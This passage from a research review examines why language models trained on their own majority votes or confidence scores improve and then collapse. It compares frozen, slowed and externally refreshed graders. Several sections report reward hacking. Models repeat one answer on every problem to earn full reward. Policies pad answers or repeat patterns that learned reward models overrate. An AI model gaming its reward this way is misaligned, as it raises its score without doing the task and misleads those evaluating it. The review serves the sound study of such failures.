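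The theorem explains why a model becomes more certain, but not why it becomes less accurate. It treats each problem on its own, and in the tests that support it, the model also trains on one problem at a time. In ordinary training, all the problems share the same weights, so an update for one can change the majority answer to another.

Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that changing votes alone may not explain the collapse. They collected eight outputs for each of 1,024 prompts, scored them once by majority vote, and made 1,024 updates with those stored rewards. Agreement reached 100%, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero even though the votes never changed. However, the outputs became increasingly out of date, and He and colleagues had already found that many updates on old outputs cause a rapid collapse, so the experiment does not isolate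 the effect of a fixed vote.

### Training on fewer problems

Collapse also depends on how many different problems the model sees. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random seeds and got the same results.

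Too much repetition cannot explain this result, because the smallest set was safe even though the model trained on each of its problems 600 times, compared with about once for the largest set. The smaller sets also changed the model less. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. He and colleagues suggest that the model adjusts its answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

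Training on small sets remained safe even when the votes were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect but had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but accuracy on the AIME and AMC tests had gone up. Because the labels contained almost no correct answers, the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had, as with the random rewards that Mao and colleagues tried.

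These results favour test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer, often a small set, without knowing the answers. He et al. trained on the 40 questions of an AMC test and saw accuracy rise and level off on those questions and on the 2024 AIME. Shafayat et al. also found no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. For nearly every question, the model settled on a single response, but its accuracy stayed high.

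A small training set limits how far the damage spreads, but majority voting can still collapse on as few as 30 questions if the model has almost no correct answers to reinforce. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models on six sets of test questions. On the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, majority voting collapsed for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had starting accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, the lowest in the study. In the Qwen run, the majority answers were almost all wrong from the beginning, yet the share of samples that agreed with them rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

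### Other models and subjects

Majority voting did better in Wang and colleagues' full results than the AIME failures suggest. Of the 30 combinations of model and test, 23 ended with higher accuracy than before training, four ended with lower accuracy, and three collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct improved on all six tests. These figures would reflect any late decline, because they come from the end of each run rather than its best point. A reward for low entropy did much worse, collapsing in 11 of the 30 cases. The study has no comparison with reference answers, and it gives little evidence about training on large sets, since its largest has 1,351 questions.

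Low starting accuracy doesn't explain every failure. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 43.5% of those 1,351 mathematics questions correctly before training, and majority voting still made it collapse.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, did include reference answers in their comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems. The self-graded models often improved early and then declined sharply. As accuracy fell, each batch contained fewer different final answers, until the models gave the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues found the same end state.

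For the runs that collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint, a saved version of the model that they chose using reference answers. At that checkpoint, majority voting had achieved 75% to 83% of the improvement that came from reference answers, averaged over nine tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. The entropy reward worked about as well as majority voting on the two Qwen models, but even its best Llama checkpoint was slightly worse on average than the original model.

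Rewards based on a model's own answers have worked less well outside mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared reference answers, majority voting and self-certainty on mathematics, science and graph problems, using 1,024 training examples. Majority voting helped only the models with extra mathematical training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both mathematics and science, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a time but collapsed after 500 steps.

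Self-certainty collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. In an earlier study, He and colleagues had found it to be among the most stable of the five rewards they compared, but they had tuned its settings separately for a single model and ran the comparison for only one pass through the data. The later result makes it unwise to treat self-certainty as a safe alternative to voting.

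The amount and type of earlier training also mattered when He and colleagues tried majority voting on other models. Two base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, both collapsed, Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200 and Llama-3.1-8B by step 40. A version of Llama with further training on example responses took longer to collapse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has had similar further training, did not collapse during the experiment, and its reward accuracy stayed above 80%.

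Larger size did not protect models from collapse, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for considerably longer than the 4-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues trained seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and reward accuracy fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longest tended to gain the most from ordinary training with reference answers.

Rahman and colleagues directly tested the role of earlier training. They took Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed under majority voting, and trained the base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model substantially. It did not when they used the same text and problems but removed the reasoning from the solutions. So a model family that fails under self-grading may succeed with the same reward after different earlier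 training.

He and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable and say that methods differ only in when it happens. This fits most long runs on large data sets, but their own DeepSeek result is an exception, at least while the experiment lasted. Ye and colleagues report another exception. They rewarded each answer according to its share of the votes, but blocked the updates from acting directly on the tokens of the final answer, so training could change only the reasoning before it and the surrounding format. The reward still depended on the current model's answers, but training remained stable on all three models, and average performance came within one percentage point of training on reference answers.

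## Why does self-grading work at first and fail later?

A model that trains on its own majority votes can improve for hundreds of steps even though many of those votes are wrong, and then get much worse under the same reward. Wilson, Huang and Huang explain the early success in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), and Ding explains the later failure. Both explanations start from the shared weights, which the convergence theorem leaves out.

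### Why wrong votes can do little harm

A training program adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems before it updates the model. Wilson and colleagues used batches of 256. Most of the change in the model's output on any one problem comes from the other problems in the batch. When Wilson and colleagues moved Qwen3-1.7B-Base a small distance along one problem's gradient, the output on that problem changed less than twice as much as when they moved the model along a different problem's gradient. In all three models they checked, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the output on that problem when the batch had 64 or more problems.

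A wrong label therefore barely affects the problem it belongs to. Many wrong labels become dangerous if their errors push the weights in the same direction. A hundred identical errors add up to a hundred times the size of one, whereas a hundred unrelated errors of equal size partly cancel and add up to only about ten times.

To make this exact, let G_true be the batch update that reference answers would produce, and G_vote the update that majority votes produce from the same outputs. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

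G_vote = (1 − s) G_true + E

where E is at right angles to G_true. The number s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true update that the vote fails to deliver. Shrinkage only shortens the step, much as a lower learning rate would. The ratio m = |E|/|G_true| is the misdirection, which measures how far the vote turns the step away from the true direction. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

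(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + m²)

With no misdirection the cosine is 1, even if the vote delivers only half of the true update.

Now suppose that a fraction ε of the B problems in a batch have a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues prove that

m² = ε · (ℓₑ²/ℓ_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here ℓₑ and ℓ_g are the typical lengths of one problem's error and true gradient. The alignment ρₑ measures how much the errors on different problems point in the same direction, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, and ρ_g does the same for the true gradients. If ρₑ is zero, misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate, but if ρₑ is positive, misdirection never falls below about ε(ℓₑ/ℓ_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), however large the batch.

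For example, suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, errors and true gradients have the same typical length, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated to each other, misdirection is 0.26 in a batch of 256 problems and 0.07 in a batch of 4,096. If the errors are as well aligned with each other as the true gradients are, misdirection is 0.45 in the smaller batch and still 0.40 in the larger one.

### Measured gradients

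Wilson and colleagues measured how well the errors cancel in three Qwen and two Llama models. They stored a compressed gradient for every output, which let them compute the update under any reward from the same outputs. Even two true-reward updates had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different problems, because most of a gradient is specific to its problem. After they corrected for this sampling noise, the cosine between the vote update and the true update was 1 within error on all five models. The estimates are less precise for the two Llama models, where the 95% intervals reach down to 0.92 and 0.94.

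In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems compared. A small step along the vote update would still have raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, with nearly all of the benefit coming from the other problems in the batch. Among problems with wrong majorities, the average cosine between two problems' true gradients was 0.0066, while the average cosine between their vote errors was 0.0002, no higher than with random rewards.

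These measurements help explain how majority-vote training can correct answers that the vote itself gets wrong. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. It went from right to wrong on only 3 of the other 68. One of the 134 problems appeared word for word in the model's training data, and two others closely resembled training problems.

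Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the true rewards in two sets of tests. In one, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by a single rule, choosing the longest correct outputs and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By output length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
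| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimated cosine above 1, the maximum for a real cosine. Random flips with probability ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% it keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its length. The common rule aligns the errors, and at 30% it turns the update slightly away from the true one.

A training run can fail even when its average direction is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, reports that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

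Unlike majority voting, rewards for confidence favour the same kind of output on every problem, so their errors share a direction from the start. The alignment of errors was about 0.04 for self-certainty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.0003 for majority voting. Even with output length held constant, the cosine for self-certainty was 0.97 on that model, though it was below 0.8 on both Llama models. This may partly explain why self-certainty collapsed so readily in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

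### The match is local

The two updates agree at a given set of weights, but training on the true reward still ends with higher accuracy. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with reference answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with reference answers, so training on votes mostly made the model give its most common answer more often.

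The gradient comparison also leaves out some problems. When the outputs for a problem are all right or all wrong, reference answers produce no update. The vote can still produce one when all the outputs are wrong, because wrong answers can differ. In the first batch, reference answers produced no update for 92 of the 256 problems. Including these problems barely changed the corrected cosine (0.985) but raised the batch's misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. Real training includes them, so the vote update at an actual batch size is further from the true one than the headline figure suggests.

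The errors also don't cancel completely from one step to the next. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the vote errors at two different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the true gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if each step's error had a random sign. Their runs lasted 26 steps and used less than a quarter of the training problems, whereas the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps.

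### How a shared bias grows

Some weight changes shift the answers to every problem in the same way. For example, they can make a model more likely to write short answers, use a certain format, or answer 1. Ding's theory describes how majority voting can amplify such a bias until the bias determines every answer.

Imagine N yes-or-no questions. The log-odds that the model answers yes to question i are

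zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only this question, v affects all of them, and λ sets the strength of the shared effect. At the start, half of the questions have log-odds of +a and lean towards yes, while the other half have −a and lean towards no. The number a is the initial confidence. Each question gets a vote of three, which pushes its log-odds by F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) on average, as in the two-answer model, except that p is now the probability of yes. The critical number of problems follows in five steps. (They leave out the learning rate, which cancels.)

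1. **Each question becomes more confident, but slowly.** A question receives only a 1/N share of the training, so its confidence a grows at the rate F(a)/N.
2. **The shared parameter collects a push from every question.** Each push reaches v multiplied by λ, and v passes it on to every question multiplied by λ again. All the log-odds therefore move together at the rate λ²⟨F⟩, where ⟨F⟩ is the average push. This rate does not fall as N grows.
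3. **A small bias feeds itself.** At the start the pushes towards yes and no balance, so ⟨F⟩ is zero. Suppose that chance moves all the log-odds by a small amount w towards yes. The average push becomes ½[F(a + w) − F(a − w)], which is close to F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F. So w grows at the rate λ²F′(a)w as long as the slope is positive.
4. **The bias has limited time to grow.** Dividing the growth rate of ln w by the growth rate of a gives λ²N · F′(a)/F(a). The slope F′ stays positive until the log-odds reach about 1.32, where p is 0.79 and F has its maximum, F\* = 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096. Adding up the growth until then gives a total increase in ln w of λ²N ln[F\*/F(a)].
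5. **The bias wins if it becomes large enough to flip the opposing answers.** If it starts at size δ, this happens roughly when it has grown by a factor of 1/δ.

Setting the total growth in step 4 equal to ln(1/δ) gives the critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

Below N_c, the model's answer to each question settles before the bias can change it. Above N_c, the answers settle so slowly that the bias flips those in the minority, and the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

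To illustrate the third step, let a be 0.5 and suppose a chance bias moves every question's log-odds by 0.1 towards yes. Questions that lean towards yes then have log-odds of 0.6 and are pushed towards yes by 0.067, while the others have log-odds of −0.4 and are pushed towards no by 0.047. The average push is about 0.01 towards yes, which enlarges the bias. If a is above 1.32, the push towards no is stronger and the bias shrinks.

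Training the same model against an answer key reverses this result. The push towards the right answer is then p(1 − p), which is strongest where the model is least certain. If the model leans the right way on every question, the shift weakens the push on the yes questions to 0.229 and strengthens the push on the no questions to 0.240, so training undoes the bias. The calculation holds even if the labels are incorrect, as long as they are balanced and do not change, and the model already leans towards more than half of them.

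With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.61. At an initial confidence of a = 0.5, where the model gives its favoured answer 62% of the time, ln[F\*/F(a)] is 0.514 and N_c is about 220. At a = 1.0, or 73%, ln[F\*/F(a)] falls to 0.057 and N_c rises to about 2,000. This modest increase in confidence makes it safe to use a training set nine times as large.

The first figure lies between the 128 problems on which He and colleagues found stable training and the 512 on which they found collapse, but this agreement is not evidence for the theory because nobody measured λ, δ or a for their model. The theory is better supported by the fact that all their runs had 600 steps, because in the theory the bias grows equally fast at every step, whatever the size of the training set, while the problems in a small set settle sooner. The explanation He and colleagues give, that training on a few problems changes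 the model only locally, fits the same results.

### Tests of the theory

Ding simulated the model with random sampling and batches, starting with the majority right on 80% of the questions. Above a critical number of problems, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, and the change from mostly stable runs to mostly collapsing ones took only a three- to fourfold increase in N. The other main predictions held too:

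- The critical number fell from 5,750 to 60 as λ rose from 0.035 to 0.28, slightly faster than 1/λ², as the theory predicts once δ also depends on λ.
- Making the batch 16 times as large raised the critical number only 2.2 times.
- Models that began with log-odds beyond 1.32 never collapsed, even on 16,384 problems or with ten times the usual amount of training.

The formula predicts exact numbers less reliably. With λ = 0.2 and a = 0.5, it gives a threshold of 220 problems, but the simulated threshold was near 100. Sampling noise produced an initial bias larger than 0.01, and the bias could flip answers before it reached the size that step 5 assumes. Ding got good predictions across the simulations by replacing ln(1/δ) with a single fitted constant of about 2.6.

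A real network has many shared parameters, and the strength of their effects can change during training. Ding therefore trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The network trained briefly on correct labels, then on majority votes. As predicted, collapse was more common when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less confident.

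To test the cause directly, Ding built a version of the network that scores an input, scores it again with its two halves swapped, and subtracts the second score from the first. A bias towards one answer raises both scores equally, so the subtraction removes it. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. Ding then added a shared bias back in. When its effect was at least as strong as the effect that training on a problem has on that same problem, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

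Forecasts of collapse based on the initial network were poorly calibrated. Ding compared them with the results for 154 combinations of settings and training-set size. They correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The forecasts ranked the runs by risk fairly well but were too low on average, at 46%, when 71% of the runs collapsed. For one network, the theory predicted that the bias would barely grow, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Part of the error arose because the shared effects changed during training.

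Shared weights can also protect a model if becoming surer of one answer makes it surer of its existing answers to other questions, because all of them then leave the unstable range sooner. In simulations with λ = 0.1, a protective effect half as strong as λ prevented collapse even with 32,768 problems. But in some of the Transformer runs, this protection faded within the first pass through the data.

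Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model, but Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, provide some indirect support. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, rewarding agreement among its answers, and the model ended up choosing the same letter for most of the questions. Their own theory treats each question separately, so it cannot explain this, and they point to Ding's shared effects as the missing part. They did not vary the number of questions, so their experiment does not test N_c.

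Preventing one answer from taking over does not restore accuracy. Ding added a reward for keeping yes and no equally common across a batch. In the Transformer, this stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy fell to chance because other shared directions became dominant and the network settled on an arbitrary rule that gave yes and no about equally often. Hwang and Hwang tried a bonus for rare answers on free-form mathematics problems. It kept more correct answers among the samples, but single-answer accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 48.1% under ordinary majority voting. They also prove that on an isolated question, a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change which answer is ahead.

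### From cancelling errors to accumulating ones

The two accounts fit together if a growing shared bias turns unrelated errors into aligned ones. On 100 yes-or-no questions, half with the correct answer yes and half no, the majority vote could be right on 80. If 10 of the 20 wrong votes push towards yes and 10 towards no, their effects on the shared parameter cancel. If the bias then grows until the model answers yes to everything, the vote is wrong on all 50 questions whose answer is no, and all 50 errors push towards yes. Wilson and colleagues' ρₑ has then risen from roughly zero to a high value, and a larger batch no longer cancels the errors.

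This link is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow a model into collapse and Ding did not measure the alignment of gradient errors. The slight similarity between errors at successive steps is what we would expect early in such a process, but nine steps are too few to show where it leads. One observation counts against the link. In Ding's model, answers become more certain as collapse approaches, whereas the outputs of Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote model became sharply more random after step 15, a stage of training they did not analyse.

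Because a model uses the same weights for different problems, training on one can affect its answers to others, even with an external grader. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, trained a toy classifier with correct, fixed rewards, using only Persian cats as inputs. A fixed list of four numbers stood for each kind of animal. The classifier's accuracy on Siamese cats fell, and fell faster when the two breeds were more alike in the model's representation. Shared weights alone therefore do not make self-grading fail. Under self-grading, the effects on other problems also change later rewards.

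Self-grading can fail even without a bias that all the problems share. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while models trained repeatedly on the same test questions. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 54% of the problems lost accuracy and only 0.2% became solvable. Average accuracy still rose, because the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. For the problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training.

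Wilson and colleagues found few such losses, but their model trained on new problems at each step, while Lin and colleagues' models trained on the same ones repeatedly. A wrong vote on a problem shifts the model in much the same direction each time the problem repeats, so errors that cancel across problems can still build up on a single problem. Wilson and colleagues say their result may not hold when problems repeat. The cancellation is also weaker in small batches. With eight problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for 3% to 10% of the change in its output on the Qwen3 models and for 30% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

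Outside evidence can help when a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each solution into a short program and run it, then gave extra votes to solutions whose answer matched the result. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% accuracy after training with the extra votes, compared with 15.8% with plain votes. The gain was smaller on MATH-500, from 73.0% to 74.6%, where fewer majority answers are wrong.

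The stored-reward experiment by He and colleagues is harder to fit into either account because its votes never changed. To test the proposed link directly, researchers would have to measure ρₑ at regular intervals in a run that collapses, and repeat this with training sets above and below the critical size. If the link is right, errors should become more aligned before accuracy falls, and only in the larger sets.

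## Is a target safe because it is fixed, or because it is external?

The rules of Go and the Lean kernel are both fixed and external, so we can't determine which property matters from the success of systems trained on them. Majority voting over current samples is neither fixed nor external, so its failures don't settle the question either. Some experiments come closer by changing one property while holding the other roughly constant.

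### Freezing the model's own votes

The cleanest comparison comes from Shafayat and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pseudo-labels stored from the base model's own votes. The only difference from live voting was that the labels stayed fixed, yet training was much more stable and performance was comparable. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can contribute to the instability.

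A likely reason is that a stored list blocks the easiest exploit, which is to give the same answer to every prompt. A model that always answers 1 earns the full reward under live voting, but against a stored list it earns a reward only on problems whose stored answer is 1. If that is 2% of them, its average reward is 0.02, far less than it would get by repeating the base model's usual answers. The stored answers don't have to be correct for this to work, as long as they differ from problem to problem. In Ding's theory, too, fixed labels can counteract a shared bias even when some of them are wrong.

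He and colleagues saw accuracy fall to zero in their stored-vote run, but that run also reused old outputs. Shafayat and colleagues stored only the labels, so their run is the better test of a fixed target, although it covers a single model.

We can infer little from this result about how far such a model can improve. The stored list gains no information during training, and a policy that earned the full reward would reproduce it, mistakes included. Its accuracy on the training problems would equal the share of stored answers that are correct. Accuracy on new problems has no such strict limit, because training on wrong labels can still bring out abilities the model already has.

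### Letting the votes change slowly

A compromise between frozen and live votes is to take the votes from a copy of the model that changes slowly. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes all its labels from such a copy, the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. The average follows the policy quickly at first and more slowly later. The teacher's labels became more accurate during training, whereas the accuracy of a frozen teacher's labels stayed nearly flat.

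The gain in final performance was modest. After training on MATH without reference answers, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.8% on MATH-500 with the moving teacher, 79.8% with ordinary majority voting and 82.6% with reference answers. On the 2024 AIME, the moving teacher scored slightly lower than ordinary voting, 14.5% against 15.8%.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, tested a similar idea on a run that did collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, again without the answers. After each update, the slow copy's weights change according to

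θ_slow ← m θ_slow + (1 − m) θ

where θ stands for the policy's weights and m is close to 1. With m = 0.99, the example they give, a past version of the policy loses half its influence on the average after 69 updates. For each problem, the copy writes 8 outputs and the policy writes 24. All 32 take part in the vote, but only the policy's outputs earn rewards and affect training.

Bai and colleagues also added a filter that removes unusually confident, low-entropy outputs before the vote. The filter drops any output whose entropy is below Q₁ − 0.75(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the output entropies for that problem.

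| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5% | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary voting, best checkpoint | 79.2% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary voting, end of training | 47.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Slowed voting with filter, end of training | 79.75% | 14.6% | 14.2% |

Ordinary voting left the model worse at MATH-500 than it was before training. The slowed version finished about half a percentage point above the best ordinary checkpoint, a difference of fewer than three questions in 500. It mainly kept the early gains, without needing the labelled answers used to pick out the best checkpoint. The comparison is a little unfair to the slowed version, because the best ordinary checkpoint's 79.2% comes from a run with 64 outputs per problem. With 32, ordinary voting peaked at 74.05%.

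The filter is a second change, so the table alone does not show that slower votes prevented the collapse. But Bai and colleagues also list a run that finished at 79.70%. It has the same label as the collapsed run, but it is probably M-GRPO without the filter, because its result on a programming benchmark matches the 7.43-point gain they attribute to M-GRPO in the text. If so, the filter made almost no difference on MATH-500, and the slower votes were the main reason training did not collapse.

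The claim of stability also holds only for the length of the runs, which the text does not give in updates. Nothing in the method rules out a later collapse. If all 24 of the policy's outputs ended in the same wrong answer, the copy's eight votes could not overturn it. If the policy kept giving that answer, the averaged copy would eventually give it too.

### Why target networks help in value learning

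Slowing down a self-generated target is an older idea. In value learning, a program estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Suppose it takes the action, receives a reward r, arrives in situation s′ and considers the next action, a′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The same network produces both the estimate and part of the target, so an update to one can move the other. A target network is an older copy that supplies Q(s′, a′) and stays frozen for a set number of updates before the program replaces it. The method became standard after its use in deep Q-networks, a reinforcement-learning system of 2013.

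Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, worked out when the frozen copy helps. A simplified example uses a single number, w, whose correct value is 0. The program moves w towards a target of −0.5w, but each update overshoots by covering 1.5 times the distance. Starting from 1, w goes to −1.25, then 1.56, then −1.95, and the swings keep growing. If the program instead holds each target fixed until w settles there, the targets are −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and w approaches 0.

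If the target is 1.2w instead, w goes from 1 to 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73, even if the program waits for w to settle before every renewal. Freezing the target between renewals doesn't help, because each new target is further from the correct value than the last.

In the first case, smaller steps would have worked just as well as a frozen copy. This agrees with the general result. Fellows and colleagues prove that target networks can make training converge where the ordinary method diverges, provided that the step size does not shrink to zero and the copy changes at a suitable rate. When the step size does shrink to zero, the copy makes no difference to whether training converges. (They also show that a suitable penalty on the weights can meet their stability condition without changing the solution.)

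Target networks in value learning are only partly analogous to M-GRPO. The target in value learning includes r, a reward from outside the network, so each update brings in some evidence about the task. A majority vote has no such term. If the policy and its slow copy agree on a wrong answer, that answer earns the full reward, and nothing in the reward pushes later updates away from it. Target networks are therefore good evidence that slower targets can prevent instability, but not that they can correct mistakes.

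### A frozen grader from another model

The reverse experiment keeps the grader frozen and varies its source. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained small language models to follow open-ended instructions. The reward was the log-probability that a frozen second model assigned to each output token, so text scored well when that model gave it a high probability. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight graders, including a frozen copy of itself and a model with random weights. Two other language models compared the results on 805 prompts. The table shows the results for three of the graders, with ties counted as half a win.

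| Frozen grader | Win rate against the original model | Win rate against its instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| The model's own copy | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, from another developer | 70.0% | 34.0% |

The external grader did best, but it was also a much larger model than the copy, so its size could explain the result. A larger model from the Qwen family brought no additional gain, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the difference. Being external is also not enough if the grader is weak. The smallest external grader, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, came last of the trained graders in wins over the original model, behind the model's own copy.

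Gorbett and Shirazi did not test long training runs, so their results concern the reward's quality, not its stability. They warn that the policy could drift towards the grader's style, or towards a narrow set of outputs to which the grader assigns high probability. Repetitive text might also be a problem, as it was with the entropy rewards, and freezing an external grader would not prevent it.

### Frozen reward models

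Developers have long used frozen graders in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the policy then trains against the network's scores. The reward model does not change during this training and its scores are based on human preferences, so it provides a fixed, external target.

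Training against a fixed target can still go wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the gold model rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which further training against an imperfect measure worsens the quality it is meant to measure. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better.

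*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the fault to the policy's outputs moving away from the evaluator's training data, while the target itself stays the same. Suppose that in the original comparisons, people usually preferred the longer of two answers because it was more complete. A reward model that learned to favour length would be right about most of those pairs. Once the policy started to pad its answers, the same reward model would give high scores to text that nobody would prefer. Unlike a compiler, which applies the same rules to any program, however strange, a learned grader is reliable only on outputs similar to those it has seen.

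Reward hacking against a fixed target also occurs outside language. *CoRe* (2026) describes it in a video generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, trained against a fixed reward model. The paper proposes making the target move by continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

### When a moving grader does better

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen reward model with one updated throughout training, using mathematics problems. Training with the frozen model collapsed at around step 120, when accuracy fell from about 58% to below 52%. With the updated model, accuracy reached 58.05%. As with slowed voting, the advantage was mostly that the policy kept its earlier gains, but here the run with the changing target was more stable.

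Each step of their method has two stages. In the first, the reward model scores the policy's outputs with the reference answer in front of it, and the policy trains on those scores. In the second, the reward model itself trains on a pair of outputs for each problem:

1. A rule-based program compares the policy's outputs with the reference answer, and the method picks one that the program accepts.
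2. Another language model rewrites this output so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new answer really is wrong.
3. The reward model learns to score the correct version above the altered one.

The rule-based program is a good source of correct examples but too strict to be the only grader. On a set of outputs with known verdicts, 345 of the 360 it accepted (96%) were correct. However, it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct outputs, because it often failed to recognise answers in unfamiliar formats. The reward model can handle more formats, and the program keeps correcting it as the policy changes.

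Refreshing also helped in simulated RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) again used a gold-standard reward model in place of people, and retrained the policy's reward model at each iteration. Over-optimisation became less severe as the retrained model came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three iterations, and some over-optimisation always remained. The most robust procedure also restarted the policy from the base model each time. Restarting discards the changes that earlier reward models caused in the policy, but it also limits how far the policy can be optimised.

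Retraining does not always work, however. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing in which the policy learned patterns that the reward model scored highly and repeated them in most of its responses. Retraining the reward model on examples of these patterns did not prevent the hacking, and the model's accuracy on the standard test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Keeping the preference model and subtracting penalties for particular patterns worked better. This target also moved, because new penalties were added as training exposed new patterns. The policy could then train for longer and produced better responses, but the method can respond to a pattern only after it has appeared in the outputs.

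These results are consistent with the failures of majority voting. Cooper updates the grader using answers that a program has checked against references, and the RLHF simulation updates it using gold-standard judgments of new outputs. Both updates bring the target closer to the task, whereas a renewed majority vote moves it towards the answers the policy currently produces most often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts. Freezing a learned grader prevents it from copying the policy's mistakes, but also prevents anyone from correcting its own. The source of the grader's corrections therefore seems to matter more than whether the grader is fixed.

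### When the model can judge its own answers

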